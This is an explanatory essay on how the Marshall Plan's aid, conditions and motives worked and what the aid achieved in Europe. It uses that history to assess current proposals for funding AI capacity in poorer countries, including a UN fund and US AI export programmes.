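# The Marshall Plan as a model for sharing the benefits of AI and AGI between countries

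## How the Marshall Plan worked and why the United States paid for it

Under the Marshall Plan, officially the European Recovery Program, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion in aid between 1948 and 1952. Some writers on artificial intelligence cite the plan to argue that rich countries should pay for skills, AI access and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) in poorer ones. Others cite it to argue that a US-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people do, could win other states' cooperation by offering them a share of the gains. Such an offer is a form of benefit sharing, which means giving other countries money, access or technology derived from AI without much changing the balance of power. How well either comparison holds depends a good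 deal on who paid whom in 1948 and on what terms.

### The dollar shortage

By 1947 industrial output in many European countries had returned to its prewar level, though France, Italy, West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands still lagged. The pressing problem was paying for imports of food, fuel and machinery, mostly from the United States. American sellers wanted dollars, and Europe exported too little to earn enough of them. Governments had covered the difference by drawing down their stocks and foreign assets, which were running out. *The Marshall Plan*, a Congressional Research Service history written for members of Congress, puts the region's gold and dollar deficit for 1947 at over $8 billion. By then the United States had sent about $11 billion in postwar aid, but the problem remained.

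George Marshall, the US Secretary of State, proposed a different approach in a speech at Harvard University on 5 June 1947. In the text, which the George C. Marshall Foundation reproduces in *The Speech*, he described a breakdown in trade between town and country. Farmers had stopped selling food because the cities made nothing they wanted to buy, so governments spent their scarce foreign currency on imported food and had less left for reconstruction. Marshall offered American help, without giving a sum or timetable, on condition that the Europeans jointly draft the programme themselves.

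Sixteen countries met in Paris on 12 July to agree on a joint recovery plan. American officials feared that the plan would merely list what each country wanted, so the State Department made its support depend on firmer commitments on production targets, stable currencies, lower trade barriers and a permanent joint organisation. Marshall sent George Kennan, the head of his planning staff, to tell the delegates what Congress would accept. Their report in September asked for about $22 billion over four years, some $19 billion of it from the United States and the rest from the World Bank and other lenders. President Harry Truman cut the American share to $17 billion. Congress authorised $5.3 billion for the first year, and Truman signed the *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948* on 3 April.

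In Section 114 of the Act, Congress disclaimed any commitment to give specific assistance to any country. It also limited the authorisation to twelve months so that later Congresses could decide for themselves, although European countries were planning for four years.

The United States had delivered about $13.3 billion by June 1952, equal to roughly 5% of its 1948 output. Conversions into present-day money disagree enough that it is risky to rely on any one of them. The Congressional Research Service gives $143 billion in 2017 dollars, while another common conversion gives about $141 billion in 2025 dollars.

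### One shipment, two payments

Very little of the aid reached Europe as cash. Suppose a French firm wanted an American tractor in 1949. France had already submitted its import programme for the year, and the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), the new American agency that ran the plan, had approved tractors as part of it. The firm ordered from an American manufacturer through ordinary trade channels. The manufacturer shipped the tractor, and the contract and invoice went to a bank in the United States, which paid the manufacturer in dollars from an ECA account.

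The French firm still paid for its tractor, but it paid the French government in francs. The government then had to place francs matching the American grant in a special account. Local currency that a recipient government set aside against US grants was called counterpart funds, and the government could spend it only with US agreement. The grant gave France dollars it could not earn, and it helped France a second time when the government spent the francs on a power station or a railway.

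By December 1951 the recipients had built up about $8.6 billion in counterpart funds. They earmarked some $4.8 billion for investment, 39% of it in utilities, transport and communications, and used $2 billion to pay down public debt. France alone accounted for half of the money that went into production. Britain used its share to pay down debt because it thought spending the money would add to inflation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had considerable influence where the ECA approved individual projects, but little where governments used the funds to pay off debt.

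Grants made up more than 90% of the programme, about $11.7 billion against $1.1 billion in loans. Congress had reserved $1 billion of the first year's money for loans and guaranties, but Paul Hoffman, the car-company president who headed the ECA, declined to lend more than he had to. Loans repayable in dollars would have widened the gap the plan was meant to close. Britain received the most, $3.2 billion, followed by France ($2.7 billion), Italy ($1.5 billion), West Germany ($1.4 billion) and the Netherlands ($1.1 billion), while Iceland received $29 million.

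### What the recipients had to do

The plan relied heavily on conditionality, which means making aid depend on what the recipient does. Section 115 of the Act required each government to sign a bilateral agreement with the United States. Each government promised to raise production, stabilise its currency, move towards a balanced budget, lower its trade barriers and publish quarterly accounts of how it had used the aid. It also agreed to sell the United States reasonable quantities of raw materials that America lacked.

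The recipients also had to plan together. They set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), the forerunner of today's OECD, where each government presented its yearly programme to the others and they bargained over how to divide a sum that shrank every year. This put governments under pressure from their neighbours as well as from the Americans. But the United States kept the final decision, because Section 121 barred the ECA from handing any international body its power to decide how much a country received.

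Hoffman could also stop the aid. Section 118 required him to do so if a country broke its agreement and no lesser remedy would work better, or if changed conditions meant the aid no longer suited the American national interest. The ECA used this power sparingly. It threatened Italy with a loss of aid for failing to adopt recommended programmes, and in April 1950 it withheld aid from Greece to force changes in domestic policy. The ECA got much less of what it wanted on matters that governments guarded more closely, above all exchange rates.

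Some of the conditions brought money or goods back to the United States. The US government could use 5% of the counterpart funds to cover the ECA's running costs and obtain scarce materials. By August 1951 it had committed more than $160 million to materials projects, such as nickel in New Caledonia and bauxite in Jamaica. American ships had to carry at least half the tonnage that the programme bought in the United States, if they were available at market rates. A quarter of the donated American wheat had to be shipped as flour, so that the milling was done in the United States and the by-products fed American livestock. The Congressional Research Service estimates that Europeans spent about 70% of their ECA dollars in the United States.

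Section 117(d) restricted trade across the Iron Curtain by extending American export controls to factories in recipient countries. It directed the ECA to withhold goods, as far as practicable, if a recipient would use them to make something for a non-participating European country that the United States itself would refuse to export there on security grounds. For instance, if the United States would not license the export of a machine tool to Poland, the ECA was not to supply steel for a French factory to build the same tool for Poland. A clause in section 112 also restricted American exports to non-participating European countries when supplies were short and the participants needed the same goods.

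### Why Washington paid

American officials had several reasons for funding the plan and usually gave them together. At Harvard, Marshall said the policy was directed "not against any country or doctrine but against hunger, poverty, desperation and chaos". A few sentences later he warned that the United States would oppose parties and governments that sought to profit from misery, and the Soviet embassy was sure he meant the communists. Marshall's speech drew on a memorandum by William Clayton, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, in which relief and anti-communism are hard to separate. Clayton wrote that millions of people in the cities were slowly starving and that there would be revolution if living standards kept falling. The National WWII Museum's *The Marshall Plan and Postwar Economic Recovery* reports that Dean Acheson, then Marshall's deputy, later named Clayton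 as the man with the most influence on the final plan.

The terms of American postwar aid became generous only when its purpose shifted from humanitarian relief to long-term recovery and the containment of communism. Two-thirds of the earlier aid had been loans, so humanitarian aims alone cannot explain the Marshall Plan's design.

Export markets are a stronger explanation, and a school of historians has built on it. The best known of them, William Appleman Williams, argued that the Cold War grew out of an American drive for an "Open Door" world run on free enterprise (summarised in Cox and Kennedy-Pipe, *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy*, 2005). There is some truth in this. Marshall told his audience that the consequences of a European collapse for the American economy should be obvious, and executives of large consumer-goods companies pressed for a plan that would widen their markets.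 *Helping Europe Help Itself*, from the diplomats' association AFSA, describes the executives' role but calls it an oversimplification to say they created the plan.

The law fits rather badly with the thesis that the United States paid for the plan because it was desperate to export its goods. Section 112 required the ECA to minimise the drain on American resources and to buy oil abroad wherever it could, though it had to buy American when a crop was in surplus. The ECA also helped pay for European steel mills and merchant ships that would compete with American ones, a sacrifice that congressional staff noted at the time.

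The administration made a wide range of arguments for the plan, from humanitarian duty to a future United States of Europe, and found that the need to contain communism persuaded Congress most. Senator Robert Taft, a leading Republican, saw no economic justification for the plan but still called it "absolutely necessary" to the struggle against communism. The communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 ended most of the remaining opposition.

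Germany mattered for both economic and strategic reasons. Its coal and industry had driven Western Europe's prewar growth, and American planners did not believe the rest of the continent could recover while German industry sat idle. Congress therefore had the State Department ask countries that were owed German factories as reparations to leave them in place where that would help European recovery. Three years after the war ended, Germany was expected to receive more aid than the Netherlands, which it had occupied.

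Historians have ranked these motives differently over time. *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) traces the argument from early writers such as Joseph Jones and Harry Price, who saw the plan as a defence against Soviet expansion, to Williams and Gabriel Kolko, who saw markets as the main motive. Narinsky sides with Melvyn Leffler, who argues that the plan's essential aims were to stabilise Western Europe, bring western Germany into the Western bloc and reduce Soviet influence in the East. The evidence on the whole favours a ranking like Leffler's, with security ahead of markets. But American officials thought a prosperous, trading Europe was the way to achieve security, so the two motives rarely conflicted.

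### Why the Soviet Union refused

Marshall had excluded no European country. The British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault, invited their Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, to preliminary talks in Paris at the end of June 1947, but each privately told the American ambassador that he hoped the Soviets would decline. They expected endless haggling if the Soviets joined, but openly excluding them might have set off a crisis in France or Italy, which both had large communist parties and shaky governments.

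The Soviet archives, which historians began to use in the early 1990s, show that Moscow took the offer seriously at first. On 22 June Molotov told the Polish, Czechoslovak and Yugoslav governments to try to join the programme, and he arrived in Paris with a delegation of more than 100. The Soviet Union badly wanted credits for reconstruction, and the economist Evgenii Varga had advised that the Americans needed to lend to avoid a slump at home. Moscow instructed Molotov to find out how much money was on offer and to insist that each country send Washington its own list of needs. He was to resist any joint economic plan, and any use of German resources that ignored Soviet claims to reparations.

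That left almost nothing to negotiate, since a joint plan was the one thing Congress was sure to demand. On 30 June Molotov received a cable, based on Soviet espionage in London, reporting that the British and Americans regarded Germany as the key to Europe's economy and would oppose reparations from its current production. He walked out of the talks on 2 July.

Moscow spent another week undecided about what its allies should do. On 5 July it told them to attend the larger Paris conference, denounce the plan there and leave with as many other delegations as they could. The next night it told them to delay their replies, and a day later it told them to refuse. Czechoslovakia, whose coalition government had already accepted, sent its ministers to Moscow on 9 July. According to the minutes of that meeting, which Kaplan and Mastný introduced to English readers, Stalin treated attendance as a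 test of friendship and as help for a Western attempt to isolate the Soviet Union. The Czechoslovak government withdrew its acceptance, and Poland reversed its position on the day of the meeting.

Scott Parrish interprets this record as showing that the Soviet government acted out of fear. He argues that Stalin could have tolerated an American bloc in Western Europe, but the eagerness in Prague and Warsaw showed him how easily American money might weaken his control of the East. Parrish thinks Stalin had grounds for suspicion, whereas earlier historians such as Adam Ulam had blamed a paranoid reading of a defensive American policy. State Department papers support Parrish on this, since they record Bevin telling Clayton that Russia could not hold its satellites "against the attraction of fundamental help toward economic revival in Europe". However, Parrish had no records of the Politburo's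 discussions, so he partly inferred Stalin's reasoning from cables and from what Stalin told visitors.

Narinsky accepts much of this but still calls the walkout a serious diplomatic blunder, because it gave the plan's organisers what they wanted. Bidault similarly remarked that September that Molotov had picked the only course that was certain to lose. If the Soviet Union had stayed in the talks, it could have delayed the programme for months, and Congress would probably have balked at sending the Soviets large sums.

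The Soviet Union responded with trade agreements with its allies, known as the Molotov Plan, which grew into Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. Poland received a five-year agreement with credits worth about $450 million, but overall, resources seem to have flowed from Eastern Europe to the Soviet Union. The George C. Marshall Foundation cites an estimate that the Soviet Union extracted some $14 billion from Eastern Europe between 1948 and 1953, about as much as the United States put into Western Europe. In September 1947 Stalin had nine communist parties form a coordinating body, the Cominform, to fight the Marshall Plan. By the end of 1948 communist rule had replaced the coalition governments of Eastern Europe.

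### From recovery to rearmament

The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 changed American aims for the aid, and that September the ECA told recipients that a growing share would go to rearmament. Aid to Britain stopped in December, and Ireland, Sweden and Portugal left the programme over the following months. War shortages were pushing up prices, so the ECA released $1.3 billion in counterpart funds in the last quarter of the year, and governments used two-thirds of it to repay debt instead of building.

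The Mutual Security Act of 1951 completed the shift from recovery towards defence. It authorised up to $1.022 billion more for Europe under the 1948 recovery law, but allowed the money to support military production. The Mutual Security Agency replaced the ECA at the end of that year, six months before the plan was due to end. Half of the $525 million in grants that France received for 1952–53 was for defence. Joint planning also faded. France spent its counterpart funds as it liked, and afterwards assigned suitable amounts to particular projects to satisfy the Americans.

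## What the aid achieved

Almost all the recipient countries had regained their 1938 output by 1951, according to Giorcelli's *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* (2023). They might have done so without American help, and economists still disagree about how much the aid contributed and how. Anyone who wants to copy the Marshall Plan needs to know which part of it worked. A large transfer might rebuild other economies if the money was what rebuilt Europe, but money alone could achieve little if the conditions or the training mattered more.

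### A recovery already under way

Early accounts gave the plan most of the credit for Europe's recovery. In 1970, Richard Mayne called the aid "a precondition of all later affluence and economic miracles". The historian Alan Milward rejected this view in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe 1945–51* (1984). According to Bianchi and Giorcelli's *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (2023), he argued that the recovery was well under way before 1948 and that countries had almost finished repairing their war damage. On this account, the aid mainly let the recovery continue by paying for imports that Europe would otherwise have had to cut.

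By 1947, industry in many countries was already back at its prewar level, which supports Milward. But keeping a recovery going can matter a great deal. A country that runs out of dollars for coal and grain may have to idle factories it has just repaired, and nobody can observe how deep those cuts would have been without the aid.

Italy is also an exception to Milward's account. The relief it received through the United Nations between 1944 and 1946 paid for food for undernourished children, medical care and help for refugees. Bianchi and Giorcelli report that Italy did not start rebuilding its roads and railways in earnest until the Marshall Plan.

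### The case for the conditions

The aid was small compared with the economies that received it. Italy, for instance, got an average of 2.3% of its GDP a year for five years, about a quarter of it as goods such as food and medicine. Even if Italy had invested all of the aid, and each dollar of new capital had added a generous 20 cents to yearly output, the aid would have raised Italy's growth by less than half a percentage point a year. Italian income per head grew by 6.5% a year between 1951 and 1955, according to a 2016 draft of Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*.

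In *The Marshall Plan: History's Most Successful Structural Adjustment Program* (1993), J. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen also found that the aid's direct effect, easing shortages of resources, was too small to explain much of the recovery. They argued that the aid sped up growth mainly by changing the conditions under which governments made economic policy. "Structural adjustment" in the title refers to aid or lending that requires market reforms in return, as the World Bank's did from the 1980s. Crafts (2011) also sees clear similarities between the Marshall Plan and structural adjustment programs.

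DeLong and Eichengreen thought the Marshall Plan left Europe's mixed economies relying more on markets, and less on controls, than they would have otherwise. Many governments had kept controls on prices and trade after the war. Lifting controls or balancing a budget hurts some people immediately, while the benefits take longer to arrive. In their account, American grants made reform easier to survive politically by paying for food and fuel in the meantime. The bilateral agreements also committed governments to these kinds of reforms.

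In 1992 Eichengreen and colleagues found that countries which received a lot of Marshall Plan aid recovered significantly faster than other industrial countries. They attributed most of the difference to financial stability and freer markets, because extra investment, extra imports and repairs to infrastructure explained rather little of it.

This is partly an argument by elimination, which is risky with so few countries to compare. Countries that received more aid also differed in other ways, some of which could have helped them grow. Another difficulty is that Milward, as Crafts describes him, argued that the United States could not really rebuild Europe to its own design. The ECA's weak hold over exchange rates and over Britain's use of its counterpart funds fits that view. The conditions probably did more to help governments that already wanted reform than to persuade those that didn't.

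### Roads and railways in Italy

Bianchi and Giorcelli avoided some of these problems by comparing provinces within Italy. They collected records of all 14,912 reconstruction projects the plan funded there. A simple comparison could still mislead, because the Americans might have sent more money to provinces with better or worse prospects.

Bianchi and Giorcelli used wartime bombing to get around this problem. After Italy surrendered in September 1943, Allied aircraft concentrated on roads, railways and German troops near the front. The path of the front had little to do with a province's prewar prosperity. Provinces that were bombed more heavily in this period later received more reconstruction money. An extra 1,681 tons of explosives was associated with about 22% more in grants. Bianchi and Giorcelli estimated the effect of the grants using only the differences in funding predicted by the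 bombing.

The average province received $79 million in 2010 dollars. The table gives estimates of how a further $29 million changed a province after 1952, compared with prewar levels.

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Wheat and corn production | +22% |
| Tractors | +430% |
| Agricultural workers | −23% |
| Industrial firms | +29% |
| Industrial workers | +62% |
| Service workers | +36% |

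The tractor figure looks so large partly because the average province had only about 450 tractors before the war. Still, farms produced more with fewer people, and many of the workers who left found jobs in industry and services.

Better transport seems to explain much of this. Provinces spent just over half of their grants on transport, and harvests rose only after the first large transport projects were complete. Crops that spoil quickly gained the most. The extra $29 million raised peach production by an estimated 700% but had no clear effect on potatoes or walnuts, which keep for months.

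The effects on industry took longer to appear and eventually faded. Heavily and lightly bombed provinces had similar levels of industry in 1951. The better-funded ones had pulled ahead by 1961, and their lead peaked in 1971 before shrinking over the following decades.

Bombing might have affected growth independently of the grants. Bianchi and Giorcelli reply that any such effect should have appeared soon after the war, whereas the provinces diverged only once the new infrastructure was in place. This is a good answer, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the money from the effect of the destruction. Where the bombs had destroyed more, engineers could redesign the network, for instance by adding a second track to a railway. The most heavily bombed fifth of provinces spent 80% of their grants on new infrastructure, while the least bombed fifth spent 98% on restoring what they had. The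 same grant might therefore achieve less where more of the old infrastructure is worth keeping.

It is also hard to infer the aid's effect on Italy as a whole, let alone Europe, from these estimates. Some of the new firms and jobs may have come at the expense of provinces that received less aid. Italy had also barely begun to rebuild its transport network, so repairing a railway could reconnect existing farms and factories with their customers, and the return on the money could be far higher than the 20 cents assumed above. Countries that had nearly finished rebuilding by 1948 would have had fewer such opportunities.

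### Managers and machines

The best evidence on skills comes from the US Technical Assistance and Productivity Program, which ran mostly after the Marshall Plan had ended. Between 1952 and 1958 it brought about 24,000 Europeans to the United States and cost no more than 1.5% of what the plan had spent. Groups of 15 to 20 managers toured American factories for four to six weeks. The organisers chose plants of a size that the visitors' own firms could hope to reach within ten years.

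The programme also offered firms subsidised loans to buy American machines, which could be far better than European ones. In the drinks industry, an American machine could wash and sterilise up to 200 bottles a minute, while a European one took three minutes to wash 50 and didn't sterilise them.

In *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019), Giorcelli used an unexpected budget cut to measure the separate effects of the training and the machines. In 1951, small and medium-sized manufacturers in five Italian regions could apply for training, machines or both, and 3,624 of the 6,065 eligible firms did. That December the United States cut the budget because of the Korean War, and the program went ahead in only one province of each region.

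Giorcelli compared firms in those five provinces with firms that had applied for the same help but lost it because of the cut. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have developed in the same way without the help. In an online appendix, Giorcelli shows that employment, sales and productivity followed similar trends in both groups from 1946 to 1951.

Giorcelli's *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, published in Microeconomic Insights, reports large gains from training. After 15 years, 90% of the firms that had sent managers to the United States were still in business, against 68% of the comparison firms. The trained firms' productivity rose by 15% within a year and by 49.3% over 15 years, and was still growing at the end of that period.

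Firms that received only machines gradually improved relative to their comparison group for about ten years, and then the difference stopped growing. Giorcelli concludes that they were no better off in the long run, but this seems too strong, since gains can level off without disappearing. In the 2016 draft, Giorcelli estimated that machines had raised productivity by 19.8% after ten years, with no further increase.

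More than 90% of the firms that received training adopted the American practices within three years and still followed them 15 years later. Many of these practices were basic, such as maintaining machines regularly and keeping track of orders. As the firms did better, banks became more willing to lend to them, and the firms bought more equipment. Firms that had received only machines did not later spend more on training their workers.

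Machines were much more useful to firms that also had the training. Firms that received both improved by more than the two separate effects added together. Machines alone mainly helped firms that were already productive, and Giorcelli suggests that less productive firms may not have been able to make full use of them.

These results may not hold for every training scheme. The firms had volunteered, and they were larger and more productive on average than eligible firms that didn't apply. The treated groups were also fairly small, with 146 firms receiving only training and 386 receiving both. American experts visited participants for three years afterwards, so the results reflect those visits as well as the few weeks of factory tours.

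The new methods hardly spread to other firms either. About 88% of the managers who made the trip were still at the same firm 15 years later, and their employers had little reason to teach competitors. A government would have to reach a large share of its firms directly to raise productivity across a whole economy this way.

Evidence from outside Italy is weaker but points in the same direction. Firms in Britain, France, Germany and Italy reported productivity gains of 5–10% a year from the programme, but Giorcelli notes that these reports had no proper comparison groups, and European industry was recovering anyway. A better test comes from China, where the Soviet Union supported 156 large industrial projects in the 1950s with modern equipment and training for engineers and supervisors. Giorcelli and Li, in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed the plants for more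 than four decades and found that the transfer of know-how had permanent effects. This makes it less likely that training was valuable only in Italy or only in market economies.

### What the recipients already had

Giorcelli argues that postwar Italy was comparable to some of today's developing countries. Its income per head in 1951 was about the same as China's or Peru's in 2010, and American inspectors found its factories badly organised, with frequent breakdowns. But Italy and other recipients had several advantages before the aid arrived that a comparison of incomes leaves out.

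Europe's most obvious advantage was that it already had industry. Between 80% and 90% of Italy's industrial capacity had survived the war, so a factory might need only a working railway to get its materials and reach its customers. European firms had also been roughly as productive as American ones until the mid-1920s. They had since fallen behind, but the Americans were helping to modernise existing businesses rather than creating an industrial economy from nothing.

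Recipient countries also had people who could use the help. When the productivity programme began, each country set up a national commission with senior figures from government, business and labour. Local engineers, economists, statisticians and managers staffed the centres that ran the programme. They could choose which American methods suited their firms and adapt the rest. Giorcelli considers this a key reason for the programme's success. Many European engineers did not know the latest American techniques, but they had the background to learn them quickly.

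Finally, these countries had working states. Italy had to start each reconstruction project within four months of receiving the money, and it did so for thousands of them. *Italian Economic Reconstruction and the Marshall Plan. A Reassessment* (2009) describes autonomous public boards with capable managers that set priorities for economic development and distributed the aid. This model carried over from the fascist period. Even the small firms in Giorcelli's study kept balance sheets, because the law required it.

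These advantages help explain why a few weeks of training could do so much. Italian manufacturers already had workers, buildings and customers, but poor management kept them from making good use of what they had. Skills needn't always come before equipment, though. Italian farmers gained a great deal from roads and railways because they had been struggling to get their crops to market.

In both cases the Americans investigated what was holding production back before they paid to fix it. The ECA drew on a yearly survey of Italy's economy and war damage to choose which projects to fund. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had studied more than 200 factories in five European countries, and its head of productivity concluded in 1949 that bad management was a worse problem than war damage.

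## Proposals to fund AI capacity in poorer countries

People who call for an "AI Marshall Plan" generally want a rich state, usually the United States, to spend heavily on AI capacity. Some want it to spend abroad and others at home. The schemes most like foreign aid don't use the name.

### What the label has meant

*An AI Marshall Plan* (VandeHei and Allen, 2025), a June 2025 column by two founders of the news site Axios, was about how Americans should prepare for AI. It used the name "Marshall Plan" for a better organised national effort on chips, energy and job training, and mentioned foreign aid only in passing. It also called for an American-led "super-alliance" against China that would take in Canada, Europe, Japan, India and parts of Africa and South America. Members would follow American rules on AI and help supply scarce materials such as rare earths.

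A proposal two months later was closer to the original. Kennedy (2025), in *Two Gaps America Must Close to Win the AI Race*, called for a "Digital Marshall Plan" for developing countries, where he feared that China was exporting surveillance and censorship along with its cables and data centres. Kennedy, who directs New York University's Development Research Institute, listed five measures:

- Two US government agencies, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, would join private companies in financing secure infrastructure.
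- American universities and companies would become the leading places for foreigners to train in AI and do research.
- The United States would apply AI to health care, farming, climate resilience and logistics in partner countries.
- It would offer open AI tools that protect privacy and free expression.
- It would make sure that AI supports local languages and cultures.

Kennedy named a source of money only for the infrastructure, and the two agencies he named mainly lend or invest, whereas the Marshall Plan mostly made grants. His training proposal resembles the postwar productivity programme, which brought European managers to the United States for tours of a few weeks. Students who come to an American university, however, may settle in the country.

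Kennedy wrote that his plan was strategic competition, "not charity". That description also fits the Marshall Plan, which Congress funded mainly to contain communism. However, Kennedy did not specify a budget, recipients or conditions, so it is hard to tell how similar the two plans are.

### Schemes without the name

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things a country could share: the resources for developing AI, such as compute, data and skilled people; access to finished AI systems; and some of the financial proceeds, such as part of AI companies' profits. A donor's motive might be to help poorer countries grow faster or have more say over their own technology, or to pursue its own interests abroad.

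The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sets out a plan for a Global Fund for AI, which would mainly share resources. Governments and foundations would voluntarily contribute an initial $1–3 billion. The fund would make grants over two to four years to the countries with the least AI capacity. Each country would get a minimum of skills, compute, data and models it could adapt, and would write a national AI strategy. A steering committee that included donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide the spending. The fund could make payments conditional on agreed milestones, but recipients would run their own programmes.

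The UN also suggested that big technology platforms could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion in February 2026 (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). The fund still appears to be only a proposal, with no announced pledges. It is also losing its main sponsor, as Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). In July, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) reported that more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to a separate UN-backed network for building AI capacity.

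The American AI Exports Program is much further along, but its purpose is to sell American AI. Consortia of companies put together packages with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. US officials then offer foreign buyers what they call a menu of these packages.

Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), at least 51% of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and Americans should normally own at least 51% of the company behind the model. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot join a consortium, even as local subcontractors, and the packages cannot include Chinese models. These rules recall the 1948 restrictions on trade across the Iron Curtain. In exceptional cases, a buyer country's own leading AI company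 can be the main supplier of the model or the hardware, but only for its home market. Consortia that the Commerce Department selects can get diplomatic help, faster reviews of export licences and referrals to federal lenders, but they are not guaranteed a licence or a loan.

Since September 2026, federal agencies have called AI "super intelligence", or SI, on President Trump's orders, so the programme's name has changed too. In November the Commerce Department selected the first 33 consortia (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). It had received 78 applications (Global Public Policy Institute, 2026, *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe*). A second phase, due to open on 30 November, will let companies apply for a single deal without offering all five layers.

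Some additions to the programme look more like aid. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced that the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers to help buyers use AI in public services. It also announced a US Treasury fund at the World Bank for countries that face barriers to adopting AI, but did not give the fund's size.

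The State Department's Pax Silica initiative is a supply-chain coalition that aims to reduce its members' reliance on Chinese technology. Germany and the European Union joined in June 2026, and 35 countries signed its Declaration on AI Opportunity that month, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. In August the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Pax Silica is close to the super-alliance that VandeHei and Allen imagined. A coalition built on trade offers the most to countries that already have minerals, chip factories or money, and many poor countries have none of these.

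| Scheme | What it would share | Who pays | Who has control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Marshall Plan | Resources and access | US agencies and companies, mostly through loans and investment | Kennedy does not specify |
| UN Global Fund for AI | Mainly resources | Governments, foundations and perhaps technology companies | Recipient countries |
| American AI Exports Program | Resources and access | The buyer, sometimes with a US loan | Depends on the contract, but the US still licenses chip exports |
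| Pax Silica | Mainly resources, through trade | The buyer | Each member, within US export controls |

None of these schemes would give poorer countries a regular share of the profits from AI. The Marshall Plan came closer, because American taxpayers gave up part of what their economy produced. The nearest equivalent is the UN's idea of a donation from technology companies.

### Comparing the sums

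The UN fund's $3 billion is about 2% of the Marshall Plan's $141 billion in 2025 dollars. This comparison adjusts for inflation but not for the growth of the American economy since the 1940s. By official estimates, the United States produced about $275 billion in 1948, so the plan's $13.3 billion was roughly 5% of a year's output. American output is now around $30 trillion a year, and 5% of that would be $1.5 trillion. The UN fund would be 0.2% of that.

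The fund would also spread its money thinly. The United Nations expects most of the first recipients to come from groups of vulnerable countries with 92 members in total, and expects each recipient to need roughly the same minimum capacity. If all 92 shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million. Over three years, that would be about 0.1% of GDP a year for a country with a $10 billion economy, compared with the 2.3% a year Italy received under the Marshall Plan. For an island state with a $300 million economy, it would be nearly 4% a year.

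The fund is closer in size to the postwar productivity programme, which cost at most about $2 billion in today's money. It might achieve a lot through training, as that programme did in Italy, but it could not pay for a country's imports or rebuild its railways.

American export finance looks much larger. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports that the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) has a legal ceiling of $135 billion on its outstanding loans and is using only about $34 billion of it. But the ceiling covers every industry and is a poor guide to how much the bank will lend. EXIM's *2025 Competitiveness Report* (2026) records $5.1 billion of medium- and long-term export credit for 2025. When EXIM (2026) launched its AI initiative in May, it promised "potentially billions" in financing.

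An African summit resolved in early 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund, but the United Nations found that several recent AI funding announcements did not make clear where the money would come from.

### Who can afford to buy

The difference between exports and grants is probably where the analogy is weakest. European buyers in 1948 had money but lacked dollars, whereas the poorest countries today often cannot raise enough money in any currency. The United Nations reports that expected returns there are often too low to attract enough private investment, and that private loans are extremely hard to get.

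Export loans do not solve this problem, because EXIM requires "reasonable assurance of repayment". A health ministry that no commercial bank will lend to may well be unable to give that assurance.

Rich countries do not have this difficulty. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, several times the size of the proposed UN fund.

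Supporters of the exports programme could reply that the Marshall Plan served American sellers too, since Europeans spent most of their aid dollars in the United States, but American taxpayers paid for that aid. A better reply is that poorer countries may not need grants if companies will bring them AI anyway. Dennis and colleagues treat this as a real possibility. When they wrote, people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and software spreads more easily than physical technology. The argument is much less convincing for the third of humanity that is still offline, or for governments that want their own compute. The World Bank fund could help them if the Treasury puts enough grant money into it.

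### Electricity and skills

Italy had factories, engineers and a functioning state when American help arrived. Countries at the lowest of the UN's five levels of AI capacity have unstable electricity, unreliable internet connections, and little expertise in government or companies. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. A new data centre there could easily sit idle. The Italian studies give some reason to expect this, since machines alone mainly helped firms that were already productive.

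The American programme does little about these obstacles. The International Trade Administration lets companies describe plans for training and energy supply in their proposals but doesn't require either. It also favours markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. These may not be the places where AI would do the most good. Marshall Plan officials, by contrast, looked first at what a country needed.

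Supporters of funding AI in poor countries can answer that no country has to begin with a large data centre. The United Nations suggests combining a small amount of local compute with rented cloud services, and adapting existing models to local needs. Kennedy also wanted training alongside infrastructure. The Peace Corps volunteers could help with practical problems, much as visiting American experts did in Italy.

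A few cases are encouraging. Karim reports that AI monitoring of fisheries helped Kiribati recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing. Tonga is introducing AI tools that will let people deal with the government in their own language. These uses could be well worth paying for, but they are far from raising productivity across an economy.

### A supplier that can cut off access

Buyers of American AI also have to consider what happens if US policy changes. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes the American offer as a way to make partners dependent on American technology, much as Microsoft Office did with its users. GPPi expects any US administration to use access to advanced AI as "carrot and stick" as long as American companies stay ahead.

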